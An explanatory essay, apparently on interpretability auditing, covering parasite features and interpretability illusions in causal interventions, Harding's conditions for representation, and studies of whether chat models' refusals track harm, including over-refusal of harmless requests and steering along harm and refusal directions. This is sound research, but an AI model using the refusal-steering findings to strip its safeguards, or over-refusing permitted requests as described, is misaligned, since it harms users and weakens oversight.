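Mueller and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for this variable with rotations. Accuracy averaged 54% and reached 65% in the best layer. Sutter and colleagues got much better results on the same model with rotation+linear, using 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test items. Swaps at layer 20 worked best.

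Three further checks suggest that the carry variable is a parasite feature. Without them, an auditor could easily have accepted this result, because the system adds correctly, the map is linear, and the swaps work on new sums.

The researchers first changed what the carry was supposed to do. They still divided inputs into sums with and without a carry, but trained the map to move the answer by some number n from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With n = 3, for example, the swap above should turn 91 into 88. No sensible way of adding has such a step, yet for every n they tried, at least 96.6% of swaps gave the intended answer. These rival procedures did so well that success with 10 is poor evidence for a carry step.

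The researchers next examined the plane formed by the learned map's two coordinates. They took points throughout the plane, moved a randomly chosen prompt to each, and recorded how the output changed. They did the same for the gender rule and for genuine agreement, in which singular subjects take singular verbs and plural subjects take plural ones.

| What the map was trained to find | Where normal prompts lie in the plane | Moving from one class to the other |
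|---|---|---|
| Gender controls verb number | both classes where the output doesn't change | does not change the verb |
| The carry adds 10 | both classes where the output doesn't change | does not change the sum |
| Subject number controls verb number | each class in the region of its own verb | changes the verb |

For the carry, the two classes lie at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie at the ends of the other. If we put the classes at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), swapping one coordinate moves a prompt to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the answer changes. Swapping both coordinates moves it to the other class's normal position, where the answer stays the same. Because the model gives the correct sum at both normal positions, it can add well and still contain a parasite feature.

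The map for genuine agreement came from the same class, so the pattern isn't just a product of how the researchers drew the plane. This map worked best at layer 2, where it scored 4.3, meaning that swaps made the intended verb about 74 times more likely relative to the other verb.

The last check was to remove the plane from the hidden state at layer 20 and let the model finish its sums.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
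|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Random planes (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry. A model that lost its only record of the carry should therefore get many sums wrong, but this one got only three more wrong per thousand. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for removed parts, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't fully establish that the model never used the plane. They could not run this check on the gender rule because the model doesn't follow that rule.

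Llama may still have a carry step, even if this plane contains something else. The model might represent the carry non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out, or in another layer. Researchers also disagree about how language models add. *All for One* (2025) describes an earlier study that found a collection of heuristics, each working on a limited range of inputs, but reports a single general-purpose mechanism in its own experiments.

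For addition, the parasite feature that the researchers found required the extra stretch, and plain rotations gave low scores. So the false carry doesn't show that rotations alone would have fooled an auditor. An auditor who permits only rotations is safer here, but the theorem proves that a rotation can find a parasite feature in a model that meets the conditions, so she has no guarantee for the next model or the next step.

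### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had argued about a closely related problem for several years. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used the term "interpretability illusion" for a swap that seems to change a variable the model uses but instead activates a normally inactive pathway. They illustrated it with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third.

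The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. Suppose a tester swaps along the direction that weights these two units equally, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. Both units rise by half the difference between 5 and 1, so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The tester gets the source's answer without changing the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output.

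Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the two-name task that Sutter and colleagues later gave to the Pythia models. They searched in two places for a direction that encodes which name comes first. The first was a block in layer 8 that expands the hidden state to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it back to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded state, which form the compression's null space. The second was the main hidden state after the same layer.

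| What the researchers swapped | Average shift towards the other name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole expanded state | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the main hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A shift above 100% means the model, on average, scored the other name higher after the change. In the expanded state, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the compression discards. In the main hidden state, most of the effect remained, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as genuine.

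In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argue that depending on a null space is not a fault, because inputs cause variation in many directions and a network need not keep that variation out of the directions that don't affect its later steps. A good representation can therefore lie partly in a null space.

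Their main example is the copying network. The direction of its third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the direction that both sides consider genuine.

However, this result depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues left it at 0.45, but they mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code scales it to 1. At that length, the swap produces the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in the footnote that scaling makes the discrepancy larger, which is wrong for this network. But the scaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because the remainder always lies on the same line when a network has a single output. We therefore can't tell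 from the copying network whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also disputed the experimental evidence. They interpreted 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure in a model that does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They pointed out that the average shift can reach about 50% even if the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so three parts with this much influence would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts.

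The −8% seems to be the most important number, because it shows that swapping the whole expanded state didn't move the model towards the other name at all, although swapping one direction inside it did. The false carry follows the same pattern, since swapping one coordinate changes the sum but swapping the whole plane does not. The disagreement was apparently friendly, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov's paper published in 2024.

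Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features, but their own argument doesn't depend on a null space. The discriminative direction may encode something that the model uses for other purposes, and the steering direction may be active when the model runs normally. The problem is that the map joins two causally unrelated directions, and Wu and colleagues' defence of null spaces doesn't address this problem. The addition result also can't be dismissed for low accuracy.

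The weak point is that Sutter and colleagues don't formally define "causally unrelated". They think two directions generally qualify if they concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the other controls the output. The carry and a change of 10 in the answer are related in arithmetic, so the case against the carry step has to rest on the experiments.

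### States that the model never reaches by itself

Any swap can create a hidden state that the model would not produce on a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. They also measured such departures in language models under three common methods, including the rotation-based search.

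Some departures are harmless because the swap moves a state only along directions that don't affect later steps. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their small networks, a change meant to turn class B into class A does produce the answer A, but through a unit that is inactive on every normal input of either class. The same altered state can also make the network answer C in a context where it normally wouldn't, and an auditor who tested only the original context would miss this.

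As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to the search that favours maps whose swapped states stay close to the average of normal states with the same values of the procedure's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departure from normal states without lowering swap accuracy. They caution that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful.

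Parasite features can be harder to notice than hidden pathways of this kind. Sutter and colleagues class them as harmful departures but note that the model may reach the swapped state naturally on other inputs. Suppose that *a* in the two-number example stands for the subject's gender and *b* for its grammatical number. Swapping "the woman" into "the man" then produces (1, 1), the state that "the women" would normally produce. An auditor who checked only for unusual states would find nothing wrong.

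## Three conditions for saying that a state represents something

The false carry step came from a map that joined two unrelated directions. An auditor can avoid that mistake, find a real internal state that leads to refusals, and still have no reason to say it stands for harm. It might stand for dangerous topics, or for whatever a hired reviewer would mark. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for such claims and worked out how to test each one in a language model. Geiger, Harding and Icard later adopted them. To say that a state represents a property in some task, we need to show the following.

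1. Information: the state carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the property.

Harding took the conditions from ideas that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. She calls the conditions building blocks for a theory, but adds in a later version that language-model researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

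Her tests divide the model at a chosen layer. The upstream part turns the request into a hidden state, and the downstream part turns that state into a reply. The tester also has to specify a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

### Information about harm

To test the first condition for H, a tester labels requests as harmful or harmless and trains a probe to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe is accurate on requests that weren't in its training data, the state carries information about harm.

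The justification comes from information theory. If Z is the label and h the hidden state, the information that h carries about Z is

$$I(Z;h) = \text{entropy}(Z) - \text{entropy}(Z \mid h),$$

the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the hidden state. If half of the requests are harmful, the uncertainty at the start is 1 bit. Suppose a probe always gives the right label a probability of 87%. Its average loss is −log₂ 0.87, or about 0.2 bits. A probe's expected loss is never smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so the state carries at least 0.8 bits about harm.

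This condition is easy to meet. Even an untrained transformer's hidden state almost always identifies the whole request, so it carries complete information about every property the text determines, including whether the request contains an even number of vowels. Harding's version is somewhat stricter because it requires finding a probe that works on new inputs, but a powerful probe may do most of the computation itself.

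### Whether the model uses it

The second condition requires an experiment. Harding describes an intervention called "ablate", which removes information about one property and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. If *a* is the intervention and *g* a probe, it has to satisfy

$$\text{entropy}\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > \text{entropy}\big(g_Z(h)\big), \qquad D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0.$$

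The first part means that the intervention makes probes for harm less certain. For example, if it lowers the probability a probe gives to "harmful" from 99% to 50%, the probe's uncertainty rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The second part means that probes for any other property Y give nearly the same predictions as before ($D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are). If the model's output then gets worse in the way we would expect, the model was using the information about harm.

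Both parts are hard to satisfy in practice. Nobody knows how the downstream part of the model reads harm from the hidden state, so the first inequality has to hold for every probe that could plausibly approximate that process. Harding recommends training several linear probes, each no larger than necessary. A tester who causes only one probe to fail may leave information the model can still read, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

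The opposite mistake is changing too much. Harding imagines a researcher who removes information about singular and plural from the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us". As the researcher predicted, the model no longer clearly favors "waves" over "wave". But the intervention has also scrambled the model's analysis of which words belong together, and that could have caused the result. Since no tester can train a probe for every property, Harding suggests keeping the change small and comparing it with random changes of the same size.

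Ablation must also change the output "in an expected way". Suppose a model puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are" after a singular subject. If ablating grammatical number leads to 50% on each, the model was probably using number. If it leads to 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the output is worse, but the model still represents the subject as singular.

Under the refusal rule, R = H · (1 − E), removing information about harm should make refusals less reliable for users without an exemption. It should not change replies to exempt users, who should get an answer whatever the value of H. If those replies also change, the tester has probably disturbed something besides H. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a simpler experiment of this type, in which removing a direction associated with harm lowered refusal rates, mostly at one layer. The false carry step would fail the condition, because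 Llama added almost as well without it.

A topic detector could meet both conditions if most harmful requests concern weapons or drugs. Harding, too, proposes experimenting on inputs that have one property but not the other. She allows that if two properties occur together in the training data and nobody can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

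### How a state can be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one, so information in his sense is never false. Harding's measure is looser, since a state can carry 0.8 bits of information about harm and still fail to match it on some requests. But we can't tell from the measure whether those mismatches are errors or the state stands for something other than harm.

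Her test for misrepresentation uses inputs on which the system fails. An intervention called "correct" changes the hidden state so that the predictions of probes for a property come closer to the true label, again without disturbing other properties. If the system's output then improves in an expected way, the original state misrepresented the input.

Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the hidden state so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result is consistent with her explanation.

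The same test works for the nurse who asked about the largest safe dose of a painkiller. Suppose a probe on the hidden state gives "harmless" a probability of 10%, which is 3.3 bits from the true label. The tester changes the state until the probability is 80%, or 0.3 bits away. If the model now answers the nurse, it had refused because the state misrepresented the request as harmful. If it still refuses, something else caused the refusal, perhaps a separate state that controls whether the model refuses.

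All of this assumes that "harmless" is the true label and that answering the nurse is an improvement. Both assumptions come from the tester, who chose the property and the measure of good output.

### A description with the mistakes built in

Geiger, Harding and Icard show how much depends on that choice. They imagine a network that almost perfectly follows the procedure for comparing two pairs, but treats one pair of different items as the same. Under this procedure, it seems natural to say that an internal state misrepresents that pair. We could also describe the network by a slightly different procedure, whose comparison step makes an exception for that pair. This description fits perfectly, and under it the state is never wrong.

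We can do this to the refusal rule. Let H* be a variable that equals H except on questions like the nurse's.

| Request | H: is it harmful? | The system's state | H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How to sharpen a kitchen knife | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The largest safe dose of a painkiller | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A structural test that compares the two descriptions will score H* higher, because H* predicts every refusal. We can add an exception to H* for each further mistake we find, until the description is exact and nothing is left to count as a mistake. Misrepresentation is therefore the hardest condition. To say that the system judged harm and got it wrong, we have to choose the less accurate of two causal descriptions, and we can't justify that choice by accuracy.

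Some philosophers drop the condition that a representation can be mistaken. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so criteria for detecting representations need not include this condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which has its own requirements of accuracy and use, considers it redundant for its purposes. Dropping it may be right for a general theory, but doesn't help with a documented procedure. A developer who says that its system *judges* whether requests are harmful implies that some judgements could be mistaken, and an auditor can't report how often they are without knowing what counts as a mistake.

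### Simplicity, correction and function

Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two possible reasons for preferring H to H*. One is that H is simpler, since it needs no list of exceptions, and simpler procedures may predict new behaviour better. But the simpler property can also be the wrong one. For example, "mentions a drug and a dose" is much simpler than "harmful", and it might describe the system just as well.

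The other reason, taken from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, is that a larger system may treat the output as an error and tend to correct it. If the company reviews refusals, finds the nurse's question and retrains the model, H is the ideal the model moves towards. This standard is easy to check because reviews and retraining leave records. But it can't be applied to a company that never reviews refusals, and a company that corrects every refusal that annoys a customer is moving its model towards something other than harm.

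A third standard is function, or what a state is for. Nicholas Shea explains representations as internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlations, and that interact in internal processes to serve some task or function. Natural selection and learning can supply the function by stabilising what works. Whether a representation is incorrect depends on this function.

For example, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why we see spots when we press on our eyes. If we described these neurons exactly by what causes them to fire, we would say they signal "light or pressure", and they would never be wrong. But scientists say they represent light, because their function is vision, so the spots count as a mistake.

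This is hard to apply to a language model because a model has several candidate functions. Harding notes that developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it with a different objective. Models also learn from examples in the prompt, and people abandon the less successful models. It isn't obvious which of these processes sets the standard.

The nurse's case shows why the choice of standard matters. If the standard is whatever tuning rewarded, the state correctly represents "a reviewer would mark this request". We can say the state was wrong about harm only if the standard comes from a broader function, such as preventing harm, which was the company's reason for hiring the reviewers.

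Philosophers who agree on function also disagree about whether a state can misrepresent in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose a new type of fraud appears after training, and the state for H stays off because nothing in the training data resembled it. The network hasn't malfunctioned. On Harding's reading of Shea, the state can still misrepresent, but she reports that theories like Karen Neander's would usually deny this. An auditor who followed Neander would have to distinguish the system's errors from changes in the world, and might conclude that a model that misses every new type of fraud hasn't misrepresented anything.

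Harding avoids these disputes by stipulating the task, and an auditor can do the same by taking the task from the developer's document. If the document says "harmful", then answering the nurse is the better output and the state was wrong. This makes the test possible, but whether the state represents harm then depends partly on a document that the developer could rewrite at any time.

### New kinds of harmful request

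Checking how a network generalises depends less on anyone's choice of standard. Geiger and colleagues report Shea's 2007 argument that we should attribute representations to a network only if they are pivotal to how it handles new cases. They find this sensible, at least when we want to predict behaviour on a broad and vaguely defined task.

A state that represents harm should respond to a letter meant to talk a confused relative out of her savings, even if every example used to find the state was about explosives. H* would do badly on new cases like this because its list of exceptions covers only past mistakes and doesn't predict new ones.

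Probes for harm often fail this test. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, for every model and dataset. On new datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns rather than the meaning of harmfulness.

A high probe score on familiar requests is therefore poor evidence for even the first condition. But this is primarily a failure of the probes. A probe trained on one collection of requests may score well by detecting a phrase they share, even if the model also has a more general state. To find out about the model, an auditor has to test what the model uses.

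### Two inputs that always agree

A published puzzle shows that swaps cannot replace new inputs. A circuit has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An internal state S copies X₁, the output copies S, and X₂ has no effect on the output. In every test case, X₁ and X₂ happen to have the same value.

Let X₁ mean "about weapons or drugs" and X₂ mean "harmful", and let an output of 1 be a refusal. A researcher proposes the wrong causal model, in which X₂ determines S and S determines the output.

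| X₁ (topic) | X₂ (harm) | What the circuit does | What the wrong model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | answers | answer |
| 1 | 1 | refuses | refusal |
| 1 | 0 | refuses | answer |
| 0 | 1 | answers | refusal |

If the test set contains only requests of the first two kinds, the wrong model passes. It also passes every swap, because setting S to 1 produces a refusal and setting S to 0 produces an answer, as the model predicts. Unlike a match that relies on a parasite feature, this false match needs no unusual alignment map. S is a real state on the path to the output, and the researcher is wrong only about what sets it. Replacing S directly can't reveal that mistake, because the replacement overrides whatever set S.

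Requiring every causal explanation to state the inputs it covers, here those where X₁ equals X₂, would prevent wrong predictions, but the explanation would still name the wrong cause on those inputs. An auditor of the refusal rule would have told the public that harm triggers refusals, when only the topic does.

Adding requests from the last two rows solves this case but not the general problem, because for any finite list of inputs we can invent a system that matches the proposed model on all of them and departs from it on the next. An auditor therefore always relies on some assumption about which systems training is likely to produce. The best she can do is list the properties that plausibly go along with harm, such as topic, rude language or a reviewer's disapproval, and include requests in which each property occurs without harm or harm occurs without the property.

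### Predicting right and wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ran the experiment with Turkish lira prices mentioned earlier and similar ones, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their five tasks included the two-name task, the price comparison, recalling facts and multiple-choice exam questions. They used the rotation-based search to find the variables behind the model's answers on ordinary inputs. They then changed something irrelevant, such as the currency or the language of the names, and predicted which answers would be right.

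Their best method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange intervention used for a new purpose. In the two-name task, the variable is whether the correct name comes first or second.

1. Run the model on the altered sentence and record the state that should hold the position.
2. Put this state into many ordinary sentences that the model is known to complete correctly.
3. Check how reliably the model now gives the name in that position.

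If the transplanted state works, the model has probably computed the variable for the altered sentence too, and its answer is likely to be right.

The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues compared their method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise right answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

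| What changed | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison: currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Two names: language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts: examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

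Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe scored higher on ordinary price questions, at 0.955 against 0.907, but its score fell sharply when the currency changed, while the simulation's fell only a little. Apparently, the probe had relied on features that correlated with right answers but did not help produce them.

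States with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally predicted right answers better, but the relation disappeared as the accuracy approached 100%. Some states in early layers passed nearly every swap and were still poor predictors. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They recommend predictive power as a second criterion for choosing between states that pass equally many swaps.

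For the refusal rule, an auditor could locate H using requests about weapons, then copy the state the model has when it processes the letter to the confused relative into its processing of the question about sharpening a knife. A refusal would suggest that the model represents the letter the way it represents a pipe bomb. If the model answers with advice about whetstones, H does not extend to the letter, at least in that layer and under that map.

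An audit can use this method only if it starts with a proposed procedure, and the search that Huang and colleagues used also assumes that the model encodes variables linearly. The method's advantage was smallest where they knew little about how the model works, as with the exam questions. The method also measures success against answers that nobody disputes, such as whether a price lies between two numbers. To score predictions about what is "harmful", an auditor would first need to adopt one of the standards above.

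### A wider structural test, or something more

A structuralist can accept most of this. Information is a correlation between requests and a state, and use is an effect of the state on the output. Tests on new requests are structural tests with better inputs. Training is also a causal process, so the auditor could examine its history as part of the pattern, along with the reviewers and the company's corrections. Harding mentions theories on which meaning depends on such "long-armed" roles, which extend beyond the model.

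Including history also helps with the case of the farmer who miscounts his sheep. People kept using the numeral "15" because of its links to fifteen sheep, not because of the miscounts. The structuralist can use this history to tell correct links from mistaken ones without mentioning meaning.

A structuralist can't look only at the model's present organisation. Two companies could start from the same untrained network and train it on the same requests in the same order. The first asks its reviewers whether each request is harmful, and the second asks whether answering would embarrass the company. By coincidence the reviewers give identical labels, so the two trained networks are identical, like Rescorla's two machines for Euclid's algorithm. A user then asks for a rude limerick about the chief executive, and both models refuse. If function sets the standard, the first model has misclassified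 the request as harmful, and the second has correctly classified it as embarrassing. An investigator could tell the two cases apart by reading the instructions to the reviewers, but not by testing activations.

The opposing view is that even a complete history of a state doesn't determine what the state is supposed to track. The nurse got a refusal because of the reviewers' labels, and the labels existed because the company wanted to prevent harm, perhaps because it feared lawsuits. These are all causes of the state, but saying that it is *supposed* to track one of them, so that a departure from that one is an error, seems to go beyond listing causes. A defender of function will answer that only some causes explain why training kept the state, but in this example the labels, the wish to prevent harm and the fear of lawsuits all do.

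Both sides would have the auditor examine the same evidence: the labelling guide, the training objectives, the record of corrections and the model's behaviour on new kinds of request. They disagree when that evidence supports more than one standard. She can then hold the developer to the word in its own document, count the model's refusal of the nurse's request as an error about harm, and report separately that the reviewers had taught the model to make that error.

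## Whether a model refuses because it judges a request harmful

The refusal rule with H and E is a made-up example. OpenAI publishes a more complicated rule, in which harm is one of several reasons to refuse. Researchers have looked inside chat models for a state that represents harm and leads to a refusal.

### OpenAI's rule as a causal model

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out steps for deciding which instructions a reply should follow. The assistant "must first identify all possibly relevant candidate instructions" and then filter out those that don't apply. Each instruction has one of five authority levels, listed here from highest to lowest: root (rules that nobody can override), system (OpenAI's adjustable rules), developer (a customer who builds a product on the model), user, and guideline (defaults that context can override). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*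 list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither entry mentions a change to these steps.

For each candidate instruction i, the filter needs three variables.

- M: the instruction conflicts with an applicable instruction of higher authority.
- S: a later message at the same level supersedes it.
- K: it is probably a mistake.

The instruction applies only if all three are 0:

$$A_i = (1-M_i)(1-S_i)(1-K_i).$$

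The reply should follow every instruction with A = 1, as far as the model is able to.

Because M depends on which higher instructions apply, the calculation has to start at the root level and work down. Suppose OpenAI asks for short replies in its system message, the developer asks for only JSON (a data format for programs), and the user asks for a reply that begins with "Hello". The developer's instruction applies and overrules the user's, so the reply should be short JSON.

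A tester could take the value M = 1 for the developer's instruction from another conversation, in which the system message forbids JSON. After this swap, the developer's instruction no longer applies, so nothing overrules the user's. Under the procedure, the model should then give a short reply that begins with "Hello". A model that had only learned to favour developers over users would give the same ordinary reply without the swap, but it might have no state where making the swap produces the "Hello" reply.

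For refusals, we can split the conflict with higher instructions into two variables. Let H be 1 if answering would break a rule against serious harm, and let P be 1 if some other applicable instruction forbids an answer. Then

$$R = 1-(1-H)(1-P),$$

so either reason is enough. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up the model to give cooking advice and a user asks for the latest sports news. The assistant politely declines, with H = 0 and P = 1.

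H is also narrower than the everyday sense of "harmful". OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse only when the chain of command requires it, and gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A state that responded to every kind of harm would be on for this request, even though H is 0.

OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the company's evaluation suite for measuring how well its models follow the Spec. Outside researchers can't run structural tests on the models behind ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't release their weights. The experiments below used smaller models that anyone can download, mostly from other developers.

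### Harmless requests that models refuse

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the hidden state controls whether chat models refuse. Other researchers often assumed that this direction represented harm. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues challenged this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama 2 and Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion.

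They recorded hidden states at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes the fixed markers that chat software adds after the request. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered.

Harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless requests that it answers can't show whether its internal states reflect harm or refusal, because the two always occur together. Requests the model gets wrong can separate them, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" when the model refuses it. At the end of the request, the states for these errors mostly resembled those for other requests with the same degree of harm, but at the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other requests that got the same response.

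The researchers then built a classifier that sorts requests by the hidden states at the end of the request, averaged over all layers.

| Requests that the model got wrong | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused: sorted as harmless | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmful but answered: sorted as harmful | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The first row is strong evidence that something other than this harm state can cause a refusal. If the state alone determined refusals, these requests should have been sorted as harmful. A word such as "kill" may be enough to cause a refusal, or some state that works like P may cause it.

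The second row is weaker. For Qwen2, 54.6% is barely above chance. In the other 45.4% of cases, the model may have answered because its harm state failed to register the harm, as the documented rule predicts when H is wrongly 0. But in the remaining cases, the state registered harm and the model answered anyway.

A developer would want to know which of these failures happened because, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains, they need opposite remedies. If the model no longer represents the harm, it needs more or better safety data, but if it represents the harm and doesn't act on it, the developer has to repair the later step. The developer can't tell the two failures apart from refusal rates. The researchers tried to distinguish them with a probe but withdrew the result, partly because their evidence was only correlational.

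### Asking a question to which "no" means harmless

Zhao and colleagues also changed hidden states directly. They calculated a harm direction as the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction in the same way from refused and answered requests. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

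The results for Llama 3 show why getting a refusal is not enough.

1. The researchers added the harm direction to the hidden states of harmless requests. In the best layer, the model refused 94% of them.
2. The harm direction therefore influences R.
3. They added the refusal direction instead, and the model refused 100%.
4. If producing refusals were the test for H, the refusal direction would be the better candidate.
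5. Under the documented rule, setting H to 1, setting P to 1 and setting R to 1 all lead to a refusal, so the refusals cannot show which of these variables the researchers changed.

The researchers needed a question to which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse would produce different answers. After each request, they added "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also the kind of word a model uses to refuse.

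| Direction added to a harmless request | Ordinary prompt | Question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | answer | "No" |
| Harm | more refusals | shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal | more refusals | mostly stays at "No" |

The harm direction made the model more negative in one setting and more affirmative in the other, so it can't simply promote negative words. The refusal direction pushed the model towards negative words in both settings. These results are much better evidence than the refusals. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for their other models and for other wordings of the question.

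In a later, less encouraging experiment, Reblitz-Richardson (2026, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a second test on Llama, which compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same size, the harm direction reversed no judgements and even moved the replies towards "safe". An auditor who repeats the experiment should include a random-direction control from the start.

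Even a clear result would not rule out that H detects topics such as weapons and drugs rather than harm, since turning on a topic detector could also make a model say that a request might cause harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm directions differed between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. A model may therefore have several states for particular dangers, and what researchers call H may be their average.

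### Many ways to control a refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusals in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They searched for cones, which are sets of all the directions we can make by adding up several perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts:

$$r = \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

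They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model, and checked them by sampling 256 directions from each. Since the search selected directions for their effect on refusals, it provides no evidence about which of them, if any, represents harm. But control of refusals seems a poor way to identify H, because so many different directions can control them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, describing steering as reducing a rich internal structure to "a coarse behavioral knob".

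Copying a real state from one request to another has the same limitation. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports an experiment much like the earlier swap between the pipe bomb and the kitchen knife. At layer 16, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of a harmful prompt into the same position in another prompt, then let the model continue. In the case they describe, this changed the model's control of refusal but not its understanding of the task.

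A probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well, scoring 0.946 where 0.5 is chance. But the copied state could have carried a judgement of harm, the decision to refuse, or both. The swap replaced the whole state at the last token of the prompt, which is where Zhao and colleagues found states grouped by refusal. The researchers themselves conclude from their other experiments that a model can represent harm without that representation controlling its final behaviour.

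### How far apart harm and refusal are

Other results make the separation look less clear. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned wherever it could estimate both, with similarities between 0.76 and 0.97 of the attainable maximum. But *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported the same structure in five model families.

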